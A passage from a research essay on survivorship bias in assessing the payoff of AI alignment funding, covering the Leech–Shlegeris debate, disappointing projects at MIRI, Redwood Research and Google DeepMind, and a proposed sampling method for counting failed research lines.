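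The return on research should include benefits wherever they arise, but a funder who wants more alignment techniques needs to know the hit rate for alignment alone. A report can give both hit rates. If 2 of 20 lines led to alignment techniques and another 5 found uses elsewhere, the hit rate is 10% for alignment and 35% for any use. The broader rate needs a strict standard for what counts as a use, such as a named organisation that chose the method for a real task. Almost any line that lasted for years will have helped somebody with something, so a looser standard would leave hardly any failures to count.

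## Does the bias distort comparisons with dedicated alignment funding?

Survivorship bias can distort these comparisons in either direction. Dedicated alignment funding is money given expressly to reduce risks from advanced AI, mostly by philanthropists and AI companies. People who ask whether it has achieved more than ordinary academic research tend to compare the best results of each and leave out the failures.

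For example, many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supported AI safety partly because so few people worked on it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world did. Gavin Leech (2020) replied on the movement's online forum, in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, that these figures left out academics whose research on other problems also helped. He thought their contribution was at least of the same order as the movement's own.

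His two groups only roughly match public science and dedicated funding. He counted university researchers as dedicated if they worked expressly on the risks of advanced AI, and he didn't ask who paid the other academics. The post also predates ChatGPT, so its headcounts are long out of date, but current figures wouldn't change the strengths and weaknesses of the reasoning.

### Leech's model

Leech started with an estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then calculated SR, the share of their work that was relevant to the safety of very advanced AI:

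SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of systems like today's.
- CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning control of much more advanced systems.

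The first half of the formula covers researchers who help by accident. For example, someone who stops a program from breaking down when its input is noisy makes it both more capable and safer. The second half covers researchers who were already working on safety. Leech multiplied SR by the number of academics to get the relevant effort, then cut the result by 80% because he assumed adjacent research was that much less effective than research aimed directly at the problem.

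We can run the model once with invented inputs. Suppose there are 100,000 academics, C is 90%, and S, CS and SL are 10% each:

SR = (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.019

This is equivalent to 1,900 full-time researchers, or 380 after the discount. Leech cites a review of AI safety research in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the effective altruism movement. With these inputs, academia would have contributed more than three times as much as this group did.

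But SL appears in both halves of the formula, so the result is proportional to it. If SL were 2%, the 380 would fall to 76 and the dedicated researchers would be ahead. Leech had no measurement of SL. He said his estimates had an enormous range and warned readers not to trust the averages.

The model also counts effort, not results, so its answer would be 380 whether the academics had solved every problem they worked on or none. Leech chose the 80% discount for the sake of argument, as a figure he considered very high, and not as a measure of productivity.

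The model has a denominator, which a lineage lacks, but it has no data on outcomes for the numerator. Leech came close to naming the missing figure when he said that the question "How often do scientists inadvertently solve a problem?" deserved its own post.

### Nine academic ideas and two dedicated ones

As a check, Leech tried to think of academic work that had helped with AI safety. His list includes:

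- AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learner
- Gödel machines (2003), theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement
- inverse reinforcement learning
- imitation learning, in which a program copies demonstrations
- TAMER (2009)
- adversarial training (2015), in which developers train a system on examples chosen to make it fail.

Leech then turned to dedicated alignment research, where the review of 2019 had identified about 50 paper-sized pieces of work. He thought two of their ideas were more significant than anything on his academic list. One was that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of limited services rather than a single agent. The other was mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system that pursues goals of its own.

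Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that Leech's conclusion didn't fit his own count of nine academic contributions in two decades against two stronger ones from dedicated alignment research in a single year. Shlegeris thought alignment needed people concentrating on it, and guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He still gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was right about the relative contributions.

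Leech agreed that weighting by value was better than a simple count, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way. He admitted that his list wasn't systematic. The nine items were "just notable things I happened across", and he was optimistic that there were many more because "even I could come up with 9".

That is a reasonable inference about how many academic successes exist, since a longer search would probably find more. But it doesn't help estimate the hit rate, and Shlegeris's objection has the same weakness. Comparing two ideas in one year with nine in twenty years counts only the successes on both sides, so the result would be the same whether the dedicated researchers had abandoned five projects that year or five hundred.

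The review of 2019 counted about 50 pieces of dedicated alignment research, leaving out work that MIRI kept private. Two important ideas from that total is a rate of about 4%. There is no comparable figure for the nine academic ideas. The two dedicated ideas were also only about a year old when they were called important, so that judgment was partly a forecast.

In the invented example, Shlegeris's 70% would mean that the 110 dedicated researchers produced 70% of the value and the academic effort produced the other 30%, as much as another 47 dedicated researchers would have. Spread over 1,900 full-time equivalents, that makes each about 2.5% as productive as a dedicated researcher, so the discount should be about 97.5% rather than 80%. The arithmetic supports Shlegeris if we accept the 70%, but he offered that figure as an impression of the work he knew about. Both men also had some stake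 in the answer. Leech was a PhD student, which he declared as a conflict of interest, and Shlegeris worked for one of the dedicated organisations.

Some of the entries are doubtful successes. No computer could run AIXI exactly. TAMER resembles RLHF but probably wasn't its source, and the best-known 2015 paper on adversarial training came from Google. Counting only techniques in use would remove much of the academic list and both ideas from dedicated funding, which aren't techniques.

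### MIRI's 2017 programme

Neither man listed any failures, but dedicated alignment researchers have described several of their own. In 2017 MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, began searching for a new basis for advanced AI that people could understand and direct from the start. It wanted to avoid the usual machine-learning method, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps until its results improve.

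MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Progress seemed too slow, given how soon they thought very advanced AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

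MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and $4.38 million of its support that year came from Open Philanthropy. The spending covers the whole institute, including relocating staff during the pandemic, so we can't tell what the failed project cost. MIRI also kept most of its research private by default and cautioned that its published work was unrepresentative.

So outsiders know that the project disappointed its leaders, but not what they tried, which makes it hard to classify. It isn't a useful negative result, because MIRI didn't publish the conditions under which the approach fails. The project is also hard to call dormant, because Soares couldn't identify the obstacle. Some staff were still trying to rescue it at the end of 2020. MIRI repeated Soares's verdict in its 2024 strategy update, and by then it was turning towards policy and public outreach.

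### An injury filter at Redwood Research

Redwood Research, another non-profit, tested whether adversarial training could make an AI system extremely reliable. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one language model to continue stories and a second as a filter, trained to reject continuations in which somebody got hurt. People used a software tool to help them find injuries that the filter missed, and the team added these examples to the filter's training data.

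The paper reports that the team could make the filter very cautious without making the stories worse, and that the failures remaining after adversarial training were less blatant. But four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a team member writing as "dmz" wrote that the team had originally aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. They fell well short, and still found failures in randomly chosen samples.

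Someone who read only the paper might well record a success, since it presents the research as an initial project with encouraging results. Only the later post shows how much more the team had hoped for. Adversarial training is also on Leech's list of academic successes, so the same technique can count as a success for academia and a disappointment for dedicated alignment funding.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

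The best-documented cutback is in research on sparse autoencoders, dictionary-based tools for interpreting language models. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and study their basic science. A year later, the team reported that it was giving this research lower priority.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a real advance, people should be able to do something useful with them that they couldn't easily do before. To test this, they compared two kinds of detector on Google's Gemma 2 model, both meant to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful.

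One detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of every number in the model's internal activity at a chosen point. The other used only one or a few items from the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The team expected the second to do better on unfamiliar requests, because using only a few meaningful concepts should make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

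They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. The test used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

Given one harmful and one harmless request from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would rank them correctly about 99.9% of the time. A single dictionary item couldn't properly separate even the training examples. About 20 items together worked well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

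The sparse autoencoder did help by revealing that all the questions in an early version of the data were harmless, so a detector could have done well just by looking for question marks. The team removed such patterns before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate what the sparse autoencoder contributed. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

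Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method had a basic flaw or needed more development. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary might have missed the concepts that mattered. They thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool and didn't ask everyone else to stop. Later that year, Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team at DeepMind had moved from trying to understand models completely to working on problems where it could measure progress.

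One company's cutback doesn't settle the outcome of a line of research that many groups pursue, and the later evidence is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports an artificial test with known answers, in which sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that the method's usefulness depended on the task and on what it was compared with. As of October 2026, this line of research is still best labelled "open".

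The case also shows how tracing lineages can favour the older sponsor. If the method becomes standard, the US National Institute of Mental Health will have a claim to some of the credit for supporting the early vision research, but if developers abandon it, probably nobody will trace the failure back to the agency.

### Which side's failures are easier to see?

For public science, it is easier to find out what researchers started. Agencies such as NSF and the NIH publish the amounts and short descriptions of their grants, whatever the outcome. These records seldom show that a project failed, though, and academics have little reason to announce it. Leech himself listed emphasising only positive effects among the weaknesses of academic research.

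Private grants are harder to follow. Some philanthropic funders publish lists of their grants, but a grant towards an organisation's general costs, as with MIRI, may not show which research it paid for. Company laboratories are harder still to follow because they don't have to publish a list of projects. If OpenAI or Anthropic tried an alignment method and dropped it, outsiders would learn of it only if somebody there chose to write about it.

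Some groups do write about their disappointing results, and MIRI, Redwood and DeepMind deserve credit for that. Smith and colleagues published their results as an informal post because they didn't think the material would make a good paper, so a search of journals and conferences could easily have missed it. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed "surprisingly few negative results" about whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. We know about the three groups' disappointments because the people involved were candid, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often dedicated research fails.

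An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a public agency and a private funder each support 40 lines of research, and four of each funder's lines succeed. The agency's award records list all 40 lines, but its researchers have publicly admitted failure in only two. The private funder publishes no list, but its researchers have written up 12 of their failures.

| | Public agency | Private funder |
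|---|---|---|
| Successes | 4 | 4 |
| Admitted failures | 2 | 12 |
| Hit rate, counting only admitted failures | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Hit rate, using all available records | 4 of 40 (10%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| True hit rate | 10% | 10% |

The agency and the private funder chose research equally well, but someone who collects admissions of failure will think the agency is far better at it, while someone who uses every available record will think the private funder is.

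Adjacent research is usually counted as part of the history of alignment only after it has helped. A failed dedicated project is still recognizable as an attempt at alignment because that was its stated purpose, but nobody records a failed project on robot control or game theory as a failure of alignment research. Leech's relevance share is meant to correct for this by estimating how much academic work was relevant, whether or not it succeeded. But people judge relevance partly by results, so an assessor in 1980 would probably not have included Barto and Sutton's project.

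### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would need a list of lines of research from each side, compiled without knowing the outcomes. For adjacent research, the assessor would have to judge relevance from the original proposals, not from later citations. If the list for dedicated alignment funding has gaps, as it would for company laboratories, the assessor could at least report how the answer changes under different guesses about the missing projects.

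Both sides would also need the same amount of time to succeed and the same standard of success. Leech's academic list covered two decades, while much of the dedicated research was only a few years old. Counting theoretical ideas for one side but only working techniques for the other would favor the first. If judges have to rate the value of each contribution, they ideally shouldn't know who funded it. That would be difficult with famous papers, but judges who work for neither side would still be better than Leech and Shlegeris judging their own sides.

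A comparison would have to include the cost of failed research. Money is a better measure of that cost than headcount because a researcher at a company may cost several times as much as a graduate student. Credit would also have to be assigned carefully, since RLHF can be attributed to both public science and dedicated alignment funding.

A commenter on Leech's post suggested separating research that improves the wider field from research on the alignment problem itself. He expected that a well-developed field would help a great deal but wouldn't solve a hard problem that few of its members were working on. If he is right, alignment needs both kinds, and asking which has contributed more overall makes little sense. A funder can still ask what another $1 million would add to each. The answer could favour dedicated research even if academia had contributed more in total, because academia's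 total comes from many more people.

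## How could an honest denominator be built?

A small team could build one from public records of research awards, by searching them for every success and taking a random sample of everything else. This is a proposal. Nobody seems to have tried it on alignment research, though medical researchers already use most of its parts. The team would:

1. Decide what to count, and write down what makes a line of research relevant and what makes it a success.
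2. Publish those rules before looking at any outcomes.
3. Choose a list of awards to work from, known as a sampling frame.
4. Search the list for every award that contributed to an alignment technique now in use.
5. Draw a random sample of the remaining awards, and ask people who don't know the outcomes which ones are relevant.
6. Use the sample to estimate how many relevant lines there were and what they cost.
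7. Report the hit rate and the return as ranges.

### Grants, programmes or lines

The team could count grants, programmes or lines of research, and the choice can greatly change the hit rate. Suppose an agency runs 10 programmes, each with 10 lines of research, and each line receives 8 grants. Two lines, in different programmes, lead to techniques in use. In each of those two lines, 3 of the 8 grants paid for work that would appear in a lineage.

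| Unit | Number funded | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| Line | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Programme | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The agency spent the same money and got the same two techniques in every row. A supporter could correctly quote the last row, while a critic could correctly quote the first.

Lines of research are probably the best unit for alignment. A technique usually grows out of several grants, so a single grant is too small to judge on its own, while a large programme may include so many approaches that one is almost bound to succeed. However, no agency keeps a list of lines, so the team has to group grants itself, for instance by putting two grants together if they pursue the same approach and the later one builds on the earlier one's methods.

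The grouping can also introduce bias. If the team treats all research on reinforcement learning as one line and all research on checking expert systems as another, the hit rate is one in two. If it splits the second into separate lines for the ONCOCIN checker, EVA, KB-Reducer and COVER, the hit rate falls to one in five. The team therefore has to set the grouping rule before anyone looks at outcomes. Regrouping the same grants doesn't change the return, because their total cost stays the same.

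### Which failures belong?

A list of successes is fairly easy to limit to alignment, but failed research led to no present-day technique that would connect it to the subject. Under the test proposed here, a failed line of research belongs in the denominator if people would have claimed it as an ancestor of alignment had it succeeded. To apply the test, the team reads what the researchers promised at the start, imagines that they achieved it, and asks whether a historian of alignment would then have named them.

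Research on verifying expert systems easily qualifies for the denominator. It aimed to show that an AI program would behave acceptably before anyone relied on it. If the methods had worked on today's systems, histories of alignment would mention them.

Cyc is a harder case, because Lenat wanted to give computers common sense, not to control them. If his plan had worked, though, today's chatbots might reason from written rules that anyone could inspect, and historians would very likely trace that back to Cyc. A team that excludes Cyc because its purpose was to make AI more capable would also have to remove reinforcement learning from its list of successes. The Amherst project on reinforcement learning had no alignment purpose either, since the Air Force was paying to examine a theory about neurons.

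Research on database indexing fails the test. An index lets a computer find a record without reading all the others, so if a failed indexing method had succeeded, databases would have been faster. AI developers presumably keep people's comparisons of chatbot answers in databases, but a historian of RLHF would hardly credit the indexing method.

The denominator depends on which ancestors the historian counts as successes. If they include theories of rational choice and automatic control, as they do in the history by Lambert and colleagues, the denominator has to include failed research on those subjects too. The team could run the test twice. A narrow version would cover only research meant to make AI systems behave as intended, and a broad version would add research on learning, decisions and knowledge. Each version needs its own list of successes, and reinforcement learning would count only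 in the broad one.

The team should also avoid choosing lines based on later events, such as how often they were cited. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* (Lalu, Montroy and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study of 76 promising animal experiments, each cited more than 500 times. Eight of the treatments (about 10%) had been approved, twice the rate among the 101 promising papers that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed. The two studies covered different years and journals, which may explain some of the gap. But a paper can also attract citations because its treatment worked, so choosing highly cited papers partly means choosing successes.

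### Judges who don't know the outcome

The obvious objection is that the test is subjective. Judges have to guess what people would have said if history had gone differently, and two sensible judges could disagree at length about Cyc. Anyone who already knows that a line of research failed may also find it easy to decide that it was never really about alignment.

Medical researchers deal with similar judgements by having two people make each one separately. Lalu and colleagues set out such a procedure for tracking treatments that worked in animals. Two reviewers practise on the first 50 studies to clarify the wording of the written criteria, then apply the criteria to every study. Before collecting details from each study, they must reach more than 80% agreement in a trial run. If they can't settle a disagreement by discussion, a third person decides.

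An 80% standard would be too low for sorting research awards, because most awards have nothing to do with alignment. Suppose two people each mark 10% of awards as relevant, purely at random. They will agree by chance on 82% of awards, since both will reject 81% and both will accept 1%. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

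At 82% agreement, kappa is 0 for these two judges. If they agreed on 94% of awards, kappa would be 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, which would be much better evidence that they were applying the same test.

Agreement isn't enough if both judges know how the research turned out, so the team should show them only what the researchers wrote at the start, without names or dates. It should also mix in some awards from successful lines so that the judges can't infer that everything they see failed. The team can then check whether the test treats both groups alike. If the judges reject the original description of the successful Amherst project, they are holding failures to a stricter standard than the one used to include successes in the lineages.

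Hiding outcomes from judges will work better for obscure projects than for famous ones. An AI researcher would probably recognise Barto's work from one sentence about learning from rewards. The team could use judges from neighbouring fields, ask them which projects they recognised, and check whether the results change without those projects.

The judges will often have little to read. NSF publishes only short abstracts of the projects it funds and treats the proposals as confidential, although an investigator may agree to share one. NSF has no abstracts on file for awards made before 1976, so a judge might have to decide from a title such as "Theoretical Physics".

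### Deciding what counts as success in advance

The team also needs a written standard for success. Lalu and colleagues count a treatment as a success if a regulator approved it, or if a trial found that it worked and no later trial contradicted that result. The requirement about later trials is useful because a promising early result stops counting once it is contradicted. They also promise to report any departure from their plan.

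Under a similar rule for alignment, a technique might count as in use if, by the end of 2026, a named developer has documented using it to train or control a released AI system and has not since reported dropping it. The rule should also set a deadline, so that the team can record young lines of research as open rather than failed.

A second pair of people should apply this rule, because looking up outcomes would bias the relevance judges' later decisions.

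### What public records contain

No single record covers all the research a team would want. The table compares five, including CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research projects it funds.

| Record | What it lists | Starts | Cost data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF awards | Awards | 1950s, but patchy before 1976 | Usually | Other sponsors |
| NASA technical reports | Reports | Before NASA's founding in 1958 | Rarely | Projects that produced no report |
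| DARPA budgets | Programmes | Depends on which documents are public | By programme | Individual contracts and classified work |
| CORDIS | Projects | 1984 | Total cost and EU share | Research funded by national governments |
| Conference proceedings | Accepted papers | 1969 for the oldest major AI conference | No | Anything unpublished |

NSF's records are probably the best starting point. NSF's *Award Search Overview* describes the search page as covering projects since 1989, which would leave out the first twelve years of reinforcement learning at Amherst, but NSF's downloadable files go back much further. UNC's guide, *NSF Award Search*, describes the data as complete only after 1976. Jones and Habermann (2025), in *Leveraging the Global Research Infrastructure*, also say that many older records lack detail, but they treat the NSF data for 2004 to 2021 as a complete list of its awards.

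The labels in old records can also mislead. *From Funding to Findings (FIND)*, an open database that links NSF awards to papers, includes a 1962 award of $35,736 for preparing a book called "The Bird Life of Texas". It lists the award under NSF's computing directorate, which did not exist until the 1980s. A team that selected only the computing directorate's awards would include this one and miss much of Barto's NSF funding, which he remembers coming from the engineering side. It would be safer to sample from all the awards and let the judges reject the irrelevant ones.

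The same database gives amounts for most of the 1960s awards, including $240,000 for computer-aided research on machine translation. But it lists $0 for one 1963 agreement with the National Academy of Sciences, probably because the money went out under separate task orders. If the team took every $0 literally, it would underestimate the cost of the research.

CORDIS lists more than 150,000 projects, from the first European research programme in 1984 to the present one. According to the EU Publications Office's *EU Funded Projects Under FP1 (1984–1987)*, records from the first programme list a project's total cost separately from the most the European Commission agreed to pay. Having both figures would help with projects that are only partly publicly funded, although national governments might have paid the rest. The raw data need a lot of cleaning. AIT, an Austrian research institute that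 maintains an improved version, considers the original data generally too poor for policy analysis.

NASA's reports and conference papers are better for finding lines of research than for counting them. A team could use them to find the research on checking expert systems, for example, but they contain little information about cost and leave out projects that ended before anyone wrote them up.

A study of one company suggests how much a record of finished work can miss. *Lifting the veil* (Criscuolo, Alexy and colleagues, 2018) used all 40,000 or so invention reports from a large technology firm whose employees had a legal duty to submit every invention. Almost half never appeared in patent records because the firm decided they contained no inventive step, and it kept some of its novel inventions secret. When the researchers added the missing inventions and repeated an earlier study of inventors,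 the main effects mostly kept their direction but changed in size. AI companies could use their own project records similarly, which may be the only way to get a full denominator for the research they pay for themselves.

Histories of DARPA's AI work can't replace its budgets. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes some disappointments, including a 1970s computer assistant for repair technicians that the agency cancelled before completion and a self-driving vehicle that began in 1984 with a $10.6 million contract and lost its funding in 1988. But it covers programmes that fit two stories, one ending in self-driving cars and the other in Apple's Siri, so a cancelled programme that led towards neither had little chance of inclusion. It also gives the cost of only a few programmes.

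Budget documents would provide the missing costs, but a budget line may combine several lines of research, and classified programmes may appear without a useful description. The team can't sample research that the documents don't identify, but it could report how the answer would change if spending on that research were, say, a tenth or half as large as the visible spending.

One option is to merge all these records. OpenAlex, a free research database, has taken in grants from more than 30 funders, including NSF, the NIH and the US Department of Energy, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). *After Researchfish*, also from OpenAlex, reports that more than half of the awards in the database are linked to at least one paper or other output. The others aren't necessarily failures, since somebody may not have recorded the link. A merged list would also need checking for projects that appear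 under two sponsors.

The team must take both the successes and the failures from the same list, whichever one it chooses. NSF's list doesn't include the Air Force grant that started the Amherst project, so a team using that list could count reinforcement learning only because NSF paid for some of the later work.

### Why a random sample isn't enough

A simpler plan would be to draw 150 lines of research at random, find out what became of each, and calculate the hit rate and return. If the true hit rate were 2%, the sample would contain three successes on average and have about a 5% chance of containing none.

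The return would be even less reliable, because a few successes usually account for most of the value. Suppose an agency funded 1,500 lines at $10 million each. Twenty-nine were modest successes worth $100 million each, and one was worth $30 billion. The true return is $32.9 billion divided by $15 billion, or about 2.2.

A random sample of 150 lines has a 10% chance of including the big success. If it doesn't, the average return will be about 0.2, and the research will look like a waste of money. If it does, the average will be about 20. The estimates would be right on average over many samples, but the team would draw only one, and its estimate would almost certainly be far from the true average.

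Backward tracing is useful here because people write histories of big successes. The team can search the list of awards for the ancestors those histories name. A random sample of the other awards can then show how much failed research there was and what it cost. Sampling works much better for failures, since they are numerous and no single one has much effect on the total.

### The estimate, with invented figures

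Suppose the search finds W successful lines, which cost C in total. The team sets aside the awards for those lines and draws n of the remaining N awards at random, so each sampled award represents N/n awards.

For every sampled award that the judges consider relevant, the team records its amount, a, and the number of awards in the list that belong to the same line, m. The estimates are:

number of lines = W + (N/n) × (sum of 1/m)

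cost of all lines = C + (N/n) × (sum of a)

The team needs to divide by m, the number of awards in a line, because a line with 25 awards has 25 chances to enter the sample. If each of its awards counts as 1/25 of a line, the whole line counts once. Without this correction, long-running lines would count too often.

In an invented example, the list contains 12,000 awards. The search finds three successful lines comprising 60 awards, which cost $45 million in total and produced techniques worth $2.5 billion. The team samples 398 of the remaining 11,940 awards, so each sampled award represents 30.

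The judges find 80 relevant awards in the sample, and every one is for $500,000. Thirty belong to lines with 10 awards each, and fifty belong to lines with 25 awards each. The sum of 1/m is 30/10 + 50/25, or 5, and the amounts add up to $40 million. So:

number of lines = 3 + 30 × 5 = 153

cost of all lines = $45 million + 30 × $40 million = $1.245 billion

The hit rate is 3 in 153, or about 2%. If the failures are worth nothing, the return is $2.5 billion divided by $1.245 billion, or about 2. Dividing by the winners' costs alone would give about 56.

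A different random sample would have given different totals. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about 120 to 186 lines and about $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion in costs. The hit rate is therefore between 1.6% and 2.5%, and the return between 1.7 and 2.5.

Those ranges describe what happened to past research. A funder predicting how similar lines of research will do faces more uncertainty, because only three successes are compatible with an underlying hit rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

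The sample can also help test the search for successes. After the judges have finished, the second pair looks up the outcome of every relevant line in the sample. If one is a success that the search missed, the search probably missed others. But a missed line with ten awards would have only about a 29% chance of appearing in the sample, so finding none wouldn't prove that the search was complete.

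Even a low error rate among the judges could noticeably inflate the estimate. The sample contains 318 irrelevant awards. If the judges wrongly accepted 5% of them, that would add about 16 awards to the 80 and raise the estimated cost of the failures by a fifth.

This is a realistic amount of work. At ten minutes an award, two judges would need about 150 hours to review the sample and the 60 awards mixed in from successful lines. Matching each of the 80 relevant awards to its line would take much longer, perhaps a day per award.

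### Credit and costs

The $2.5 billion in the example gives public research full credit for the three techniques. If other sponsors or AI companies deserve half, the return falls from 2 to 1. When the cost is uncertain too, the return could be anywhere from 0.8, with half the credit and the highest cost, to 2.5, with full credit and the lowest cost. We therefore couldn't tell whether the public got its money back, and reporting only the figure of 2 would have hidden that.

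The team should count each technique once, even if several awards on the list contributed to it. It also needs a rule for lines of research that were only partly publicly funded. For Cyc, the team would count only the public share, somewhere between $25 million and $100 million, as a cost of public research. If Cyc had led to a technique, the team should likewise credit public research with only part of the technique's value. For the hit rate, the team could include any line that got at least a fifth of its money from public sources, and check whether a different threshold changes the result.

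Old grants also need adjusting for inflation. In *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks*, Onken, Miklos and Aragon (2020) started with papers from 1980 to 1984 that acknowledged the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the NIH. They compared $19.5 billion in 2018 sales of six linked drugs with the cost of 48 grants, which had reached $82.9 million by 1984, or about $312 million in 2018 dollars. Counting only the money spent in the five years up to each paper's publication reduced the cost to $44 million, or about $165 million in 2018 dollars.

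| Cost used | Sales divided by cost |
|---|---|
| All spending to 1984, adjusted for inflation | 63 |
| Five years of spending, adjusted for inflation | 118 |
| All spending to 1984, unadjusted | 235 |
| Five years of spending, unadjusted | 444 |

None of these ratios is a return. Onken and colleagues, who worked for the institute or under contract to it, say they couldn't calculate one without knowing what everyone else had spent, what the losses were and how to divide the credit. The 48 grants also leave out research that led to no drug. But the largest ratio is seven times the smallest, and they differ only in how they treat inflation and how many years they count.

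### Tracing through citations

Computers can now do some of the tracing. *Dimensions*, a commercial database, contains about 7 million grants, 140 million papers and 1.7 billion links between its records, according to *Funding the Frontier* (2025). A program can build a citation network by starting with a group of papers, finding everything that cites them, then everything that cites those papers, and so on. It can start from any set of grants, so it can follow failures as easily as successes.

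But such a network soon connects to nearly everything. Onken and colleagues began with 18,197 papers. About 760,000 later papers cited at least one of them, and 8.4 million cited at least one of those 760,000. Patents citing papers in any of the three groups protected 774 drug products, or 72% of those with patent information in the US drug regulator's list. With only the first two groups, the figure was still 40%.

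As in the other studies of NIH funding, such a distant link is weak evidence that a drug depended on the research. One check would be to start from the same number of randomly chosen papers from the same years. If those also led to about 70% of the drugs, the connection to the institute's grants would be almost no evidence that the drugs depended on the research it funded.

Citation networks are more useful for finding cases to investigate. Onken and colleagues chose Onpattro, the first drug to silence a gene using small pieces of RNA. They found seven of its patents in the network, and the patent family of one acknowledged a specific grant from the institute. That acknowledgment is much better evidence than a chain of citations, although they chose the drug because it was interesting. AI is harder to trace this way because no regulator publishes a list of the patents behind each chatbot.

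The links from papers to funders are also incomplete. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, tested the main databases on 5,004 papers that they knew the Dutch Research Council had funded. OpenAlex and Scopus each had some funding information, though not necessarily the right funder, for 78% of them, Dimensions for 81% and Web of Science for 83%. In 2022, Kramer and de Jonge found that Crossref, a register that many other databases draw on, named the council correctly for only 53% of the papers.

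Those results are for papers that a team already knows about. Jones and Habermann found that fewer than a quarter of all journal articles in Crossref have any funding information. Coverage is worse for older papers. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) reports that Web of Science had funding information for only 5% of new papers in 2005, compared with more than 50% in 2021. For papers from the 1980s, when much of the research on expert systems and reinforcement learning took place, a team would have to read the acknowledgements itself.

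Dalsgaard and colleagues also checked 250 papers by hand against their own improved version of the Web of Science data. It listed 73% of the funders, and 96% of those it listed were correct, but it listed every funder for only 54% of the papers. Their method matched the names of frequently mentioned funders far more often than those of rarely mentioned ones. A team that relied on such links would tend to credit large agencies for research that smaller sponsors had helped to pay for.

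Automatic links can also be obviously wrong. *From Funding to Findings (FIND)* connects the award for "The Bird Life of Texas" to a 2001 paper about gene activity in blood cells and a 2025 paper about treating back pain. The award number is 6200102, and both papers' online identifiers end in those digits. A program that only counted links would record the bird book as a contribution to medicine. Checking that the subject and dates make sense would remove many such errors.

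### Using language models

A language model could read thousands of abstracts and suggest which awards are relevant or which papers are connected, but there is little evidence that we can trust its answers. When Dalsgaard and colleagues used language models to check whether a funder's name matched the right organisation, the models tended to confuse organisations or to be "confidently incorrect". These were early experiments, and newer models may well do better. But deciding whether one piece of research led to another is much harder than matching names, and there seems to be no published test of how well a model does it.

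Language models are also poor choices when the team needs judges who don't know the outcome. A model's training data probably includes many histories of reinforcement learning and few accounts of forgotten projects. If the model rates an old proposal on learning from rewards as more relevant than an equally promising one that failed, the rating may just reflect the success stories that the team wants to correct for.

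Before using a model to trace links, a team could test it on documented links, such as the one from Cyc's knowledge base to the moral reasoning program MoralDM, mixed with plausible false ones. One false link might run from Lenat and Marcus's "constitution" to Anthropic's constitutional AI, which predates it. The team would record how many real links the model found and how many false ones it accepted.

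Even a model that did well should only propose links. For each one, it should quote the passage in the later work that mentions the earlier work, so that a person can look it up. People should also read a random sample of the awards the model rejected, since any failed line it wrongly left out would otherwise be missing from the denominator.
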